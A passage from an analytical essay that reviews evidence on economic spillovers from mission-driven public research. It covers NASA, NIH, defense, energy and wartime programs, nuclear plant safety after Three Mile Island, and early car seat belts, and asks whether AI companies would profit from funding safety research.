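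NASA kept citing the old American ratios after confidence in them had faded. NASA Watch (2016) found a NASA paper that still cited returns of 33% to 43% and multipliers from about 7 to 23.4, from studies conducted between 1971 and 1997. For its newer claims, NASA (2022) used an input-output model, which tracks spending from the agency to its contractors, their suppliers and the shops where the employees of both spend their wages. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that NASA used reports of this kind to credit itself with more than $75.6 billion of economic output in fiscal 2023. NASA calls such figures conservative, but they include the demand that any government spending creates, and they don't show what people would have produced if the government had spent the money on something else or not at all.

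### Why lists of spinoffs can't settle it

NASA also says it has recorded more than 2,000 spinoffs since 1976. These are products and processes that others developed with its technology, funding or expertise. Many are real and some are valuable, but it is hard to estimate the return on the research from this list.

A list has no comparison case, so it can't show how much of the benefit would have occurred without NASA. *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976), a Mathematica study for NASA, assumed that somebody would eventually have made each advance anyway, so it credited the agency only with getting it sooner. For example, if an invention is worth $1 billion a year and NASA brought it forward by two years, NASA gets credit for roughly $2 billion, however valuable the invention is in later years.

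They asked experts outside NASA to estimate the speed-up for four technologies.

| Technology | Benefit credited to NASA |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | $5,080 million |
| Insulation for very cold liquids | $1,054 million |
| NASTRAN, software for analyzing structures | $701 million |
| Gas turbines for generating electricity | $111 million |

The total of about $7 billion was more than twice NASA's annual budget at the time. Nearly three-quarters of it came from integrated circuits, which private companies had invented and were already investing in, so most of the total depends on the experts' estimate of how much NASA sped up the chip industry. Mathematica also deliberately chose cases where NASA's role was widely acknowledged and where it expected large benefits, rather than a fair sample that included unsuccessful projects. It warned that nobody could calculate the total benefits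 of NASA's research from these cases.

A list also leaves out the cost of the years of work it took to turn space technology into something people could buy. In a set of 87 inventions that Hertzfeld examined, an average of 5.2 years passed between NASA's first payment to the contractor and the first reported commercial use. Communications satellites took about 20 years to become a fully developed industry, even though the telephone companies already had customers, money and skilled engineers. NASA's patent statistics counted an invention as a commercial success once a firm had used it in production or put it on the market, whether or not the firm made money.

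A 1977 study by the consultancy Mathtech did count these costs, for nine of NASA's more successful transfers. Its benefit-to-cost ratios ranged from 3:1 for research on how trains behave on their tracks to 340:1 for zinc-rich coatings. But it left out the cost of the original research, on the grounds that NASA would have done that research for its missions anyway. Leaving it out is fair when judging the office that helps companies adopt NASA's inventions, but not when deciding whether to fund the research.

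Popular lists of NASA spinoffs often include inventions that NASA didn't make, such as Teflon, which a DuPont chemist discovered in 1938, and Velcro, which a Swiss engineer patented before NASA existed. Credit is harder to assign when NASA did contribute something. The agency has counted magnetic resonance imaging among its spinoffs because it took some part in developing the technology, but most of the many people whose work led to hospital scanners had nothing to do with space.

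### Comparing places before and after Sputnik

The best evidence so far comes from comparing places rather than using national totals. Kantor and Whalley's working paper *Moonshot* (2023) examines whether manufacturing grew faster where NASA spent its money. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 2025.

Comparing the growth of firms that won NASA contracts with the growth of firms that did not would be misleading. NASA was in a hurry and gave contracts to firms that were already good at the relevant technology, and those firms might have grown quickly even without a space program. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed a way to identify places suited to space work without relying on NASA's choices.

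Kantor and Whalley used declassified Central Intelligence Agency reports on Soviet space technology to identify what space flight required. Soviet engineers had to solve the same physical problems as American ones, but they had no reason to favor technologies in which American firms were strong. Kantor and Whalley compared the scientific terms in the reports with the text of US patents from before 1958. They scored each industry in each county by how closely its patents resembled the technology that the Soviets later used, and classed those with scores above the median as having high space capability.

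They then followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties through ten censuses of manufacturing, from 1947 to 1992. Two of those industries, transportation equipment (which includes aircraft) and electronics, received almost 90% of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors.

To use invented numbers, suppose that after 1958 electronics grew by 60% in counties where it had a high score and by 20% where it had a low one. Some of that 40-point gap might exist because inventive places were doing well in general, so one makes the same comparison in industries that had little to do with space. If the gap there is 5 points, the remaining 35 are the estimated effect of the space race. This works only if the high-scoring places were not already pulling ahead, and the data for 1947 and 1954 show no sign that they were.

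The working paper's estimates, converted here from logarithms to percentages, were as follows.

| Outcome in high-capability space industries | During the space race (to 1972) | Afterward (to 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital | +36% | +75% |
| Productivity | −4%, not distinguishable from zero | −2%, not distinguishable from zero |

Value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of the materials it bought. The published results are similar. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published paper, Kantor put the growth at 35% to 50%.

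The contractors' industries became much bigger because they added workers and machines, not because they became more productive. If space research had been producing ideas with wide commercial uses, one would expect productivity to rise, first among the contractors and then among their neighbors. Kantor and Whalley found no such gain in other industries in the same counties, and no clear effect on space industries elsewhere that traded with those counties. The effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much larger than those in the 1960s and 1970s, though they would have grown if firms had needed a decade or two to learn how to use the new technology.

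Growth in one place can come at the expense of another. Kantor and Whalley tested for this by tracking inventors through the addresses on their patents. Inventors in space industries moved toward counties with high space scores, more strongly after 1972 than before. Similarly, only about 10% of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators at NASA's Houston center came from the Houston area. A program that hires scarce researchers takes them away from other work. However, when Kantor and Whalley allowed for both migration and trade between counties, the national effect was about the same as the local one.

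The contractors grew much as any firm does when it wins a large order, because NASA was their customer. Their growth is therefore weak evidence that research done for a mission rewards the firm that does it. An AI company that pays for its own safety research would have to gain from the knowledge it produces, and Kantor and Whalley found no sign that knowledge from the space program made firms more productive.

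Kantor and Whalley list several things that their study could have missed. It covers only manufacturing, so it would not pick up a gain to farmers from better weather forecasts, and it leaves out benefits to other countries. It also covers NASA's contractors but not the universities it funded or its own research centers, which may have done more of the basic research that tends to spread. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of the people working on NASA's programs in 1965, though a few scientists can matter more than their share of the workforce. Because the study compares places with each other, it would also miss the gains from an idea that reached every county and industry at about the same time through journals and textbooks, since all of them would have gained equally. Kantor and Whalley therefore treated their working paper's estimates of spillovers as a lower bound.

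### From 1.6 to 0.3

To compare the space race with other public spending, Kantor and Whalley calculated the fiscal multiplier of space spending, which is the extra output from each extra dollar the government spends. If space research had large spillovers, a dollar spent on it should have raised output by more than a dollar spent on something like office furniture.

Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper estimated a multiplier of 1.6, close to the 1.8 that a survey of other local spending had found. It reported that the program had "meaningful economic effects", but that these were about the size expected from any government spending. The published article, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2025), instead found "only modest economic effects" and a multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general.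 The published figure is the one to use, and it means that a dollar of NASA contracts raised local output by about 30 cents.

Whalley gave the new number in the published highlights of the American Economic Association interview but did not say why it had fallen. One possible reason is a step in the working paper's calculation. To get 1.6, Kantor and Whalley scaled the increase in value added up to total output, which includes the cost of materials that firms buy from one another. This makes the multiplier larger because it counts the same steel twice, once when the mill sells it and again when the aircraft maker does. Without that step, the working paper's numbers give a multiplier close to the published one. The average industry in a county had value added of $72 million in 1958, and the estimated effect of the space race was about 35% of that, or $25 million. Dividing this by NASA's extra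 spending of $80 million gives 0.31. The match may be a coincidence, since the revision could have changed other things as well.

The working paper also reported a social return of 77% a year, which would be exceptionally high. That figure came from the same estimates of output, so it shouldn't be cited alongside a multiplier of 0.3. It is also hard to reconcile with the lack of any productivity gain, because the extra output required extra workers and capital that could have produced something else.

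The change matters less for the question of spillovers than for NASA's reputation. In both versions, the firms grew without becoming more productive, and a dollar spent on the space race raised output no more than a dollar of ordinary government spending.

Kantor's explanation is that the Moon program "cobbled together ideas that were already existing". With lives at stake and a fixed deadline, it needed technology that worked, and the safest way to get it was to improve and combine what engineers already knew. He would expect more from programs that fund basic science, and some studies of wartime, health and energy research have found wider benefits. Whalley advises judging a mission by how much people value completing it.

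A more recent study of space patents, *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026), found that the largest surge in space innovation came in the 1990s, two decades after the last Moon landing and before startups such as SpaceX became prominent. Established aerospace firms produced most of the patents. The surge coincided with the creation of new markets, and the study suggests that the government's most important contribution may have been to set up markets in which firms could keep the profits from their inventions.

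## Defense, wartime, health and energy research

The space race made NASA's contractors bigger but not more productive. The Moon program may have been unusual, though, and research with a different purpose or under different rules might do more for the rest of the economy. Economists have studied several other missions using better methods than forecasters had in the 1970s, and some of their estimates are far larger than any Kantor and Whalley found.

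These studies all faced the same problem as Kantor and Whalley: governments tend to fund work that already looks promising. Economists therefore look for funding that was largely accidental, such as money a firm received because of a quirk in a budget rule or because it scored one place above a cutoff. They call this the source of variation, and an estimate is less reliable if the funding wasn't really accidental.

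### Health and energy grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest public funder of biomedical research, uses peer review to choose which projects to fund. Its rigid rules give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used these funding differences to estimate the effect of grants on patenting, linking grants to later patents through publication records. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. An earlier version of the estimate, summarized in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), was 3.1 patents.

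The main weakness is that the outcome is a count of patents, so a patent on a drug that earns billions counts the same as one that earns nothing. Azoulay and his co-authors offered a range of values for the patents but admitted that valuing them is difficult.

*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study by Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, which found no significant difference in how often basic and applied grants helped generate patents. Nelson and Arrow had expected basic research to spread further than applied research. In medicine, at least, a grant's classification as basic or applied does little to predict whether a company will use the results.

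Publication records don't show when a firm learns by taking a rival's product apart or hiring its engineers. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, devised a method that doesn't rely on those records. The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms, and some states add matching money, so two firms with the same federal grant can have different amounts to spend depending on their state. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which draws on an earlier version of the study, Myers and Lanahan linked the wording of the department's calls for proposals to classes of patents, then compared states with and without matching grants. This reduced the risk of crediting the department with technologies that people were already patenting.

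For every patent that grant recipients produced, spillovers led others to produce three more. About 60% of these additional patents went to people in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants were for.

A weakness of this design is that states choose whether to offer matching money, and those that do may also help their technology firms in other ways. The results also come from small firms in energy technology, a field that *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as slow to develop, technically uncertain and hard to finance privately. These traits make it more likely that the grants paid for work nobody else would have funded, but they also make the results a poor guide to companies that can raise billions.

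### Research for war

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded work on radar, penicillin and other military needs. This was applied research with urgent deadlines, the same features Kantor uses to explain the Moon program's small effects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected data on every invention the office funded and compared places and technologies that received much more of the sudden wartime spending with those that received less. The spending started technology clusters around the country, with more high-tech startups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently toward the technologies the office had funded.

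Gross and Sampat think the growth was self-reinforcing. Inventors and firms do better near others in the same field, so a place that got ahead during the war attracted more of them and stayed ahead after the money stopped. The NBER digest *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) presents this as evidence that a large mission-driven program can have far-reaching effects. Such a program can, but this evidence doesn't establish a rate of return. Some of the growth in the new clusters may have come at the expense of other places, and the office had good reason to fund the strongest laboratories, which might have pulled ahead anyway. Manufacturers may also have learned a great deal from filling the war's huge weapons orders.

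In peacetime, public research money may replace private money, as in the equilibrium argument about safety budgets. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested whether this happens using data on OECD industries and French firms. Defense budgets often change for strategic reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects, so they predicted how much defense research money each industry would receive and used changes in that prediction as their source of variation.

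Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research increased private research instead of replacing it. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies increased their own research by 5% to 6%. In a hypothetical industry where the government pays for $100 million of research and companies pay for $400 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to add $20 million to $24 million. They also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that companies in the same industry in other countries increased their research too.

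This weakens the equilibrium argument in general, but perhaps not for AI safety. A firm that wins a military research contract can hope to sell the military the finished product, which gives it a new reason to invest. A charity that pays for safety research usually offers no such customer. The link to later orders is also the study's main weakness as evidence on spillovers, because firms may have done some of the extra private research to prepare for a sale rather than to use new knowledge.

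### Narrow and open topics at the Air Force

The US Air Force gives research contracts to small businesses. Traditionally it described exactly what it wanted, such as a cheap and durable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added a competition in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The old and new competitions ran side by side under the same review process, so they provide the most direct comparison available of narrow and broad research for one mission.

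*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how far down the ranking the awards went, so no single official could push a favored firm over the cutoff. Firms on either side of the cutoff looked alike beforehand, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of winning. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

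| Outcome after the competition | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a narrow award |
|---|---|---|
| A further military contract outside the program | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| More awards from the same kind of program | No effect | Higher chance |

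Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 178% of the sample average. The open awards were smaller than the narrow ones, at about $50,000 for three months of work against $150,000 for nine. The narrow awards mostly helped firms win more awards of the same kind, and some firms live on these awards without trying to sell more widely.

The new competition attracted younger firms, many of them in places such as Silicon Valley, so the difference might have come from the firms rather than the freedom they had. When Howell and colleagues checked this, they found that open awards also helped firms that had previously applied for narrow ones, and that winning a traditional award did lead to more patents when the topic happened to be less specific. The US Department of Energy's small-business grants, which earlier research found to be commercially effective, also have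 broader topics than the Air Force's traditional ones.

One co-author worked for the Air Force, which had a stake in the reform, though the design leaves little room for favoritism. A larger problem is that the outcomes may not reflect spillovers from the funded research. Firms in the open competition often adapted something they were already developing for private customers, and an award showed investors that a very large buyer was interested. The best-known winner, the weapons maker Anduril, got its first government contract through the open competition in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. This commercial success is a poor example of a benefit outside the mission, because the customer was the mission's own funder. The study also followed the latest awards for only a little over three years.

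### Productivity in the whole economy

Studies of firms and places miss spillovers that reach everyone, as Kantor and Whalley acknowledged in their study of NASA. Fieldhouse and Mertens looked at national productivity instead in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025). They identified 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019 in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA, the NIH and the Defense Department. They read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why each change happened. Because a recovery could raise productivity by itself, they excluded 46 changes that responded to the short-run state of the economy, such as stimulus packages. Most of the rest had longer-term aims, such as reaching the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

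They followed productivity for 15 years after each change. An increase in research outside defense had no clear effect for several years. Productivity then rose slowly, and the effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. Part of the delay is the time it takes to spend the money, since research spending peaked about six years after Congress approved the money.

To get a rate of return, Fieldhouse and Mertens treated past research as a stock of capital that gradually goes out of date. A 1% increase in the government's stock was followed by a rise in business productivity of about 0.2%. But state and local governments also built more schools, roads and water systems in those years, and when Fieldhouse and Mertens removed the estimated effect of these, the figure fell to 0.11%. The stock averaged about 6% of national output, so the return is roughly

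0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8.

*The Returns to Government R&D* estimates that an extra dollar in the stock of government R&D raises national output by about $1.80 a year. Its estimates range from 140% to 210% a year, before subtracting the roughly 16% of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. The paper's first version gave 150% to 300%. For comparison, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen put the social return on companies' own research at 55%.

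Fieldhouse and Mertens also converted their preferred figure of 171% into output per dollar spent. With a discount rate of 7%, the result is 1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16), or $7.43. This happens to be close to the Midwest Research Institute's $7 estimate for NASA, which was based on an assumption rather than a measurement.

NASA is also where the result is hardest to reconcile with other evidence. When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only the changes in NASA's budget, productivity rose by about as much as it did after other nondefense increases, but later. Kantor and Whalley found no such gain, though both results could be right if NASA's ideas reached the whole country at about the same time. But the national estimate has a milder form of the weakness that invalidated the Chase study, because NASA's budget had only one large rise and fall. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity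 Growth* that national data cover about 70 years in one country. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left out the years around 1960, their result became only marginally significant. When they left out NASA, the estimate in their main specification was nearly the same but much less certain. In a version that also separated defense from other research, the uncertainty range included zero.

Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish the direction of the effect for defense research. Companies at first increased their own research by up to 85 cents for each extra dollar of defense research, but later cut it by up to 88 cents. This suggests that the gain Moretti and his co-authors measured may not last in the United States, although they compared industries across several countries and so had many more cases. Antolin-Diaz and Surico, whom Fieldhouse and Mertens cite, found long-run productivity gains from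 military spending and attributed them to its research component. The evidence on defense is therefore mixed, and Fieldhouse and Mertens's results do not show that the return is zero.

There is more agreement on civilian research. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Gazzani and colleagues (2025) estimated that each public dollar invested in innovation raised output by roughly $8, with the largest spillovers from work funded by the NIH and the National Science Foundation. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens noted that past budget cuts had fallen largely on defense research, and warned that cutting civilian research instead could harm growth more.

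### How a genome returned $141 for every dollar

The most famous estimate for a research mission is much higher than any of these. Battelle (2011), a research organization, calculated that the Human Genome Project had returned $141 for every dollar the US government put into it. President Obama cited the report, according to The Scientist's *The Payoff of Big Science*, and soon afterward proposed $100 million for a brain research program with the promise of similar returns. According to Gitlin, a policy analyst at the US government's genome institute, the foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing tools, commissioned the study.

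The Human Genome Project cost $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 prices. Battelle estimated the economic output of the sequencing projects and "associated research and industry activity" at $796 billion between 1988 and 2010, and divided that by the project's cost. Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* reported that Battelle used an input-output model, the kind NASA uses for its economic impact reports, and that economists questioned the result.

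This method inflates the return. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a genetic map, and companies that use the map later take in $20 billion.

| Step | Amount | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Count the industry's whole revenue | $20 billion | $20 |
| Add sales by its suppliers and by the shops where employees spend their wages | $40 billion | $40 |
| Start again from revenue and subtract the materials the companies bought | $12 billion | $12 |
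| Subtract what the same workers and equipment would have produced elsewhere | $4 billion | $4 |
| Subtract what companies and other agencies spent on their own research | $3 billion | $3 |
| Subtract the half that would have happened without the map | $1.5 billion | $1.50 |

The first two rows produce the kind of figure quoted in speeches. The last four rows convert that figure into an estimate of what the project added, and each requires evidence that an input-output model doesn't provide. The model assumes that the industry exists because of the project and that its workers would otherwise have produced nothing.

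The estimated return also depends on which costs are counted. In 2013 Battelle raised its estimate to $178 per dollar and $965 billion in total, this time for an advocacy group, United for Medical Research. But according to The Scientist, the total included the effects of later federal spending on genomics as well as the original project. The blogger Mike the Mad Biologist (2013), in *The Human Genome Project Is Responsbile for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars*, put the return at 65-fold, which would fit a total cost of about $15 billion. The return will also look high for any project picked afterwards as the most successful, and he argued that the gains should be set against all the NIH spending that led to nothing comparable.

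The genome project's true return could still be high, but Battelle's method can't measure it. Revenue also leaves out what patients gain beyond the price they pay, and some critics thought the project should be judged by its effect on health.

### Why the results differ

| Work | Source of variation | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues (health) | Rigid peer-review rules | 2.3 private patents per $10 million | Patents vary greatly in value |
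| Myers and Lanahan (energy) | State matching grants | Three patents by others for each one by recipients | States with matching grants may differ in other ways |
| Gross and Sampat (Second World War) | Sudden wartime research spending | Technology clusters that lasted until at least the 1970s | No rate of return; other wartime changes |
| Moretti and colleagues (defense) | Predicted changes in defense research | 5% to 6% more private research for 10% more public research | Firms may be preparing for military orders |
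| Howell and colleagues (Air Force) | Ranking just above or below a cutoff | Open awards: 12 points more venture capital; narrow awards: no gain | Short follow-up; the mission's funder is often the customer |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens (five agencies) | Budget changes unrelated to the business cycle | 140% to 210% a year outside defense; defense unclear | One country, few large changes |
| Battelle (human genome) | None | $141 of output per dollar | Counts a whole industry and has no comparison case |

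The estimates use different units, so one can't rank the programs by the size of their spillovers. But the studies suggest when spillovers are likely to be large.

Breadth helps research produce commercial spillovers, as the Air Force study shows most clearly. Fieldhouse and Mertens point to something similar when they note that 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. But the research may not need to be basic, since applied health grants led to patents as often as basic ones, and the wartime office funded applied work. It seems to matter more whether the results have uses beyond the funder's own. Radar was useful to airlines, for example, while a coating made to replace silver paint on a particular kind of aircraft may have only one buyer.

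Secrecy probably reduces spillovers, and Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest it as one reason for the weak results in defense. It can't be the whole explanation, because none of the Air Force's small-business projects were secret and the narrow ones still produced no measurable benefit. Defense research also tends to focus on developing particular products, which may limit its other uses even when the results are public.

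Spillovers also require firms that can use the knowledge, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Firms usually build it by doing their own research. NIH research reaches a drug industry with its own laboratories, and the wartime clusters brought inventors and firms together. The Air Force's open awards had larger relative effects on firms outside the defense industry. Being nearby helps but isn't essential, since about 40% of the energy spillovers went abroad.

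Civilian research took 8 to 15 years to show up clearly in national productivity, so a study that follows firms for three years may miss most of the benefit. Over a longer period, many other things change too, which makes it harder to tell what caused the gain.

### What a safety program could expect

These conditions give some idea of which safety research would help the wider economy. A published method for making models follow instructions has many possible uses, and AI companies have the staff to apply it quickly. A test for one danger is more like the Air Force's coating. It might still be the better safety investment, because its purpose is to prevent harm. A funder who chose projects for their commercial promise would tend to reject such tests and could pay for things companies were already developing, much as the Air Force's open competition attracted products that firms had started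 for private customers.

None of these studies measures whether a firm felt less pressure from its rivals. In the earlier inequality, sB + eH > C, they are mostly about B, the total commercial benefit, and the larger estimates of it are encouraging. The energy study gives a hint about s, the share the company keeps, since recipients ended up with only one patent in four, though a patent count isn't a share of profit. The Air Force study comes closest to measuring what a firm itself gains. But public money paid for much of the research, so the studies don't show C, what a company would lose by taking engineers off a product while a rival ships.

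The conditions that make B large can also make s small, since the firms best able to use the results may be competitors. The time lag is also a problem, because a gain that arrives in ten years is of little use to a company deciding whether to delay a release by a month. The lag could be much shorter in AI, though, because a new training method doesn't require a new factory.

The wartime result suggests another way safety research could matter. The office changed the direction of American invention for decades, whether or not it increased the total amount. If a safety program did the same for AI, the safer methods might eventually become the ones everybody knew how to use, and a cautious company would give up less by choosing them. That would ease competitive pressure even if no company profited from the original research. Gross and Sampat's evidence makes such a shift plausible for a very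 large program, but the office they studied spent on a wartime scale, and the government was the main customer for what it produced.

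## Research aimed at safety in nuclear power, cars and pollution control

Safety work in nuclear power, cars and pollution control is a closer precedent for AI safety than Moon rockets, wartime radar or medical research, which governments funded mainly to achieve something new. It is closer because its purpose was to prevent harm, much of which would have fallen on people who weren't customers of the firms involved.

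### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, faulty equipment and operator errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, the accident cost more than $4 billion in cleanup, liability and litigation. It also cost other companies money, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, ordered shutdowns around the country that took about 12% of the industry's generating capacity offline that year. Replacing the power from one large reactor cost about $1 million a day.

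The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says their chief executives had realized they could deal with regulators and plant problems better together. By the end of 1980, every US utility running or building a reactor had joined. INPO's staff visited plants, looked for poor performance, accredited reactor operators and told utilities what the best of them were doing. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million.

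Sharing was easier for these firms than it would be for AI companies. Most utilities sold power in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so an Illinois utility that ran its reactors well took no customers from one in Georgia. Each utility also had a selfish reason to help the others, because an accident at another plant might close its own.

Reactors later became much more productive. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the power a plant generates as a share of the most it could generate. Gallier (2020), in *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, reports that the trade magazine Nuclear News considered anything over 70% excellent when it began its survey in the early 1980s. By 2013–2015 the median was about 90%. Blake (2016), in *U.S. capacity factors*, dates the improvement to the two decades before 2000 and finds little change since.

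Gallier credits INPO with spurring this rise, but PNNL, a US government laboratory, says INPO's initiatives were only part of the reason. It attributes the gains to modified plants, better maintenance and more training. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, also lists a strong regulator and the utilities' own safety culture as reasons.

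The early figures don't look like a quick return on safety work.

| Share of time | 1975–1979 | 1980–1983 | 1984–1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 73.1% | 65.6% | 70.1% |
| Refueling | 12.2% | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Unplanned ("forced") outages | 9.4% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| Planned outages | 5.4% | 7.7% | 3.4% |

After the Three Mile Island accident, operators had to refit control rooms and carry out longer inspections during refueling. In Rust and Rothwell's data on 116 reactors, reactors on average still ran less in the decade from 1984 than they had before the accident.

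It is hard to say how much of the later improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no nonmembers for comparison. The NRC was also becoming stricter, fining the average plant about ten times as often in 1989 as in 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how the NRC expanded its own program for sharing lessons from plant problems while the industry built a separate one. State regulators also began to reward or penalize utilities based on how much their reactors ran, and fuel rods became more reliable.

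Some of the extra output came from refueling less often, not from improving safety. Utilities lengthened the planned time between refuelings from 12 months to 18. If refueling takes two months, this raises the share of time a plant runs from 86% (12 of every 14 months) to 90% (18 of every 20). The change may even have made plants slightly less safe, because unplanned outages become more common after a year without refueling.

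Safety probably improved. The average plant had 7.4 automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and 1.6 in 1990. In another study that Rust and Rothwell cite, the average time between unplanned outages rose from 26 days before the accident to 53 after it. The most plausible link between safety and output is that they share causes. A worn pump, for example, can start an accident or stop the plant. But Rust and Rothwell thought it practically impossible to separate the effect of the stricter rules from trends over time, and the same is true of INPO's effect.

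### Selling reactors to profit-seeking owners

From the late 1990s many states deregulated electricity, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which gave economists a comparison group. A regulated utility could usually pass its costs on to customers, while the new owners' revenue depended on the market price of the power they sold. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

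Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the plants utilities sold with the change at those they kept, to remove any national trend. Safety either improved or stayed the same after the sales. The plants had fewer fires, fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The plants also produced more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance rose 10%, mostly because outages were shorter.

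Hausman explains both results by the profit an owner loses when a malfunction shuts down a reactor. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market its owner made a large profit on every hour of operation. A utility that could pass on its costs to customers lost less from a shutdown.

This is Hausman's hypothesis, and other explanations are possible. A few large companies bought many of the reactors, and experience with a whole fleet may have helped them run each plant better. The improvement also came from maintenance and management, so it shows that safety can be profitable, but not that safety research is.

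Hausman's own caveats matter more. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so the study uses minor events and assumes that they rise and fall with that risk. An owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited, so the owner has too little financial reason to prevent one. The safety incentive also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. In the inequality sB + eH > C, e is the share of the harm that the firm bears. The NRC raised e by making the owner lose revenue when a plant endangered its neighbors. That incentive weakens when a plant is about to close anyway, because the owner has little future revenue to lose.

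### Whether car buyers paid for safety

A reactor's owner notices an outage at once, but a car buyer may drive for decades without learning whether the car would protect anyone in a crash. Carmakers therefore had to persuade buyers to pay for protection they hoped never to need.

Nash Motors put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. Ford made a more serious attempt with its 1956 models. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, traces Ford's attempt to research on airplane crashes, which led Cornell University to study car crashes. The Cornell researchers found that being thrown from a car more than doubled the risk of serious injury, though many people believed that it saved lives. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without, and found about 60% less injury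 with belts.

Ford fitted stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel as standard and offered belts and padding as options. It raised its advertising budget to almost $22 million and set aside a third to promote safety. One buyer in seven ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected. But Ford soon dropped the campaign, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to the Henry Ford museum's catalog entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

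Ronan disputes that conclusion, citing the demand for belts. Both sides have a point, because they were measuring different things. Some customers wanted the safety equipment, but Ford earned little or no return from it. Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so it could profit only if safety persuaded people to buy more Fords. The museum says that safety did not increase car sales, and Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* adds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet.

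Chevrolet's owner, General Motors, played down the value of seat belts. A critic at the time thought the company feared that any talk of danger would spoil the fun of driving. The industry association, which General Motors dominated, also opposed work on a common standard for belts. A standard would have helped buyers, who could not tell by looking at a belt whether its buckle would hold. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that some carmakers sold as options.

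Air bags did better commercially, and by 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered air bags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and that buyers became more willing as they heard about real crashes from friends and the media.

But regulation had helped create this market. Federal rules had put belts in new cars since 1968, but fewer than 20% of occupants wore them (Arnould and Grabowski 1981, *Auto Safety Regulation*). The government therefore decided to require protection that worked without the occupant's help, either an air bag or a belt that fastened itself. After long delays, the rule took effect in stages from the 1987 model year. Buyers in the period Mannering and Winston studied were thus often choosing between an air bag and an automatic belt, which many people disliked,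 rather than between an air bag and nothing. These buyers were willing to pay for air bags, but the study can't show that the market would have produced them as quickly without the rule.

A mandate also reduces the competitive disadvantage of spending on safety. Ford estimated that five belts would cost it about $25 a car, or more than $37.5 million for a year's production. If Ford alone had made belts standard, it would have had to raise its prices or accept a lower profit while General Motors did neither. A law requiring belts in every car makes both companies pay, which eases the competitive pressure even if the belts earn nothing.

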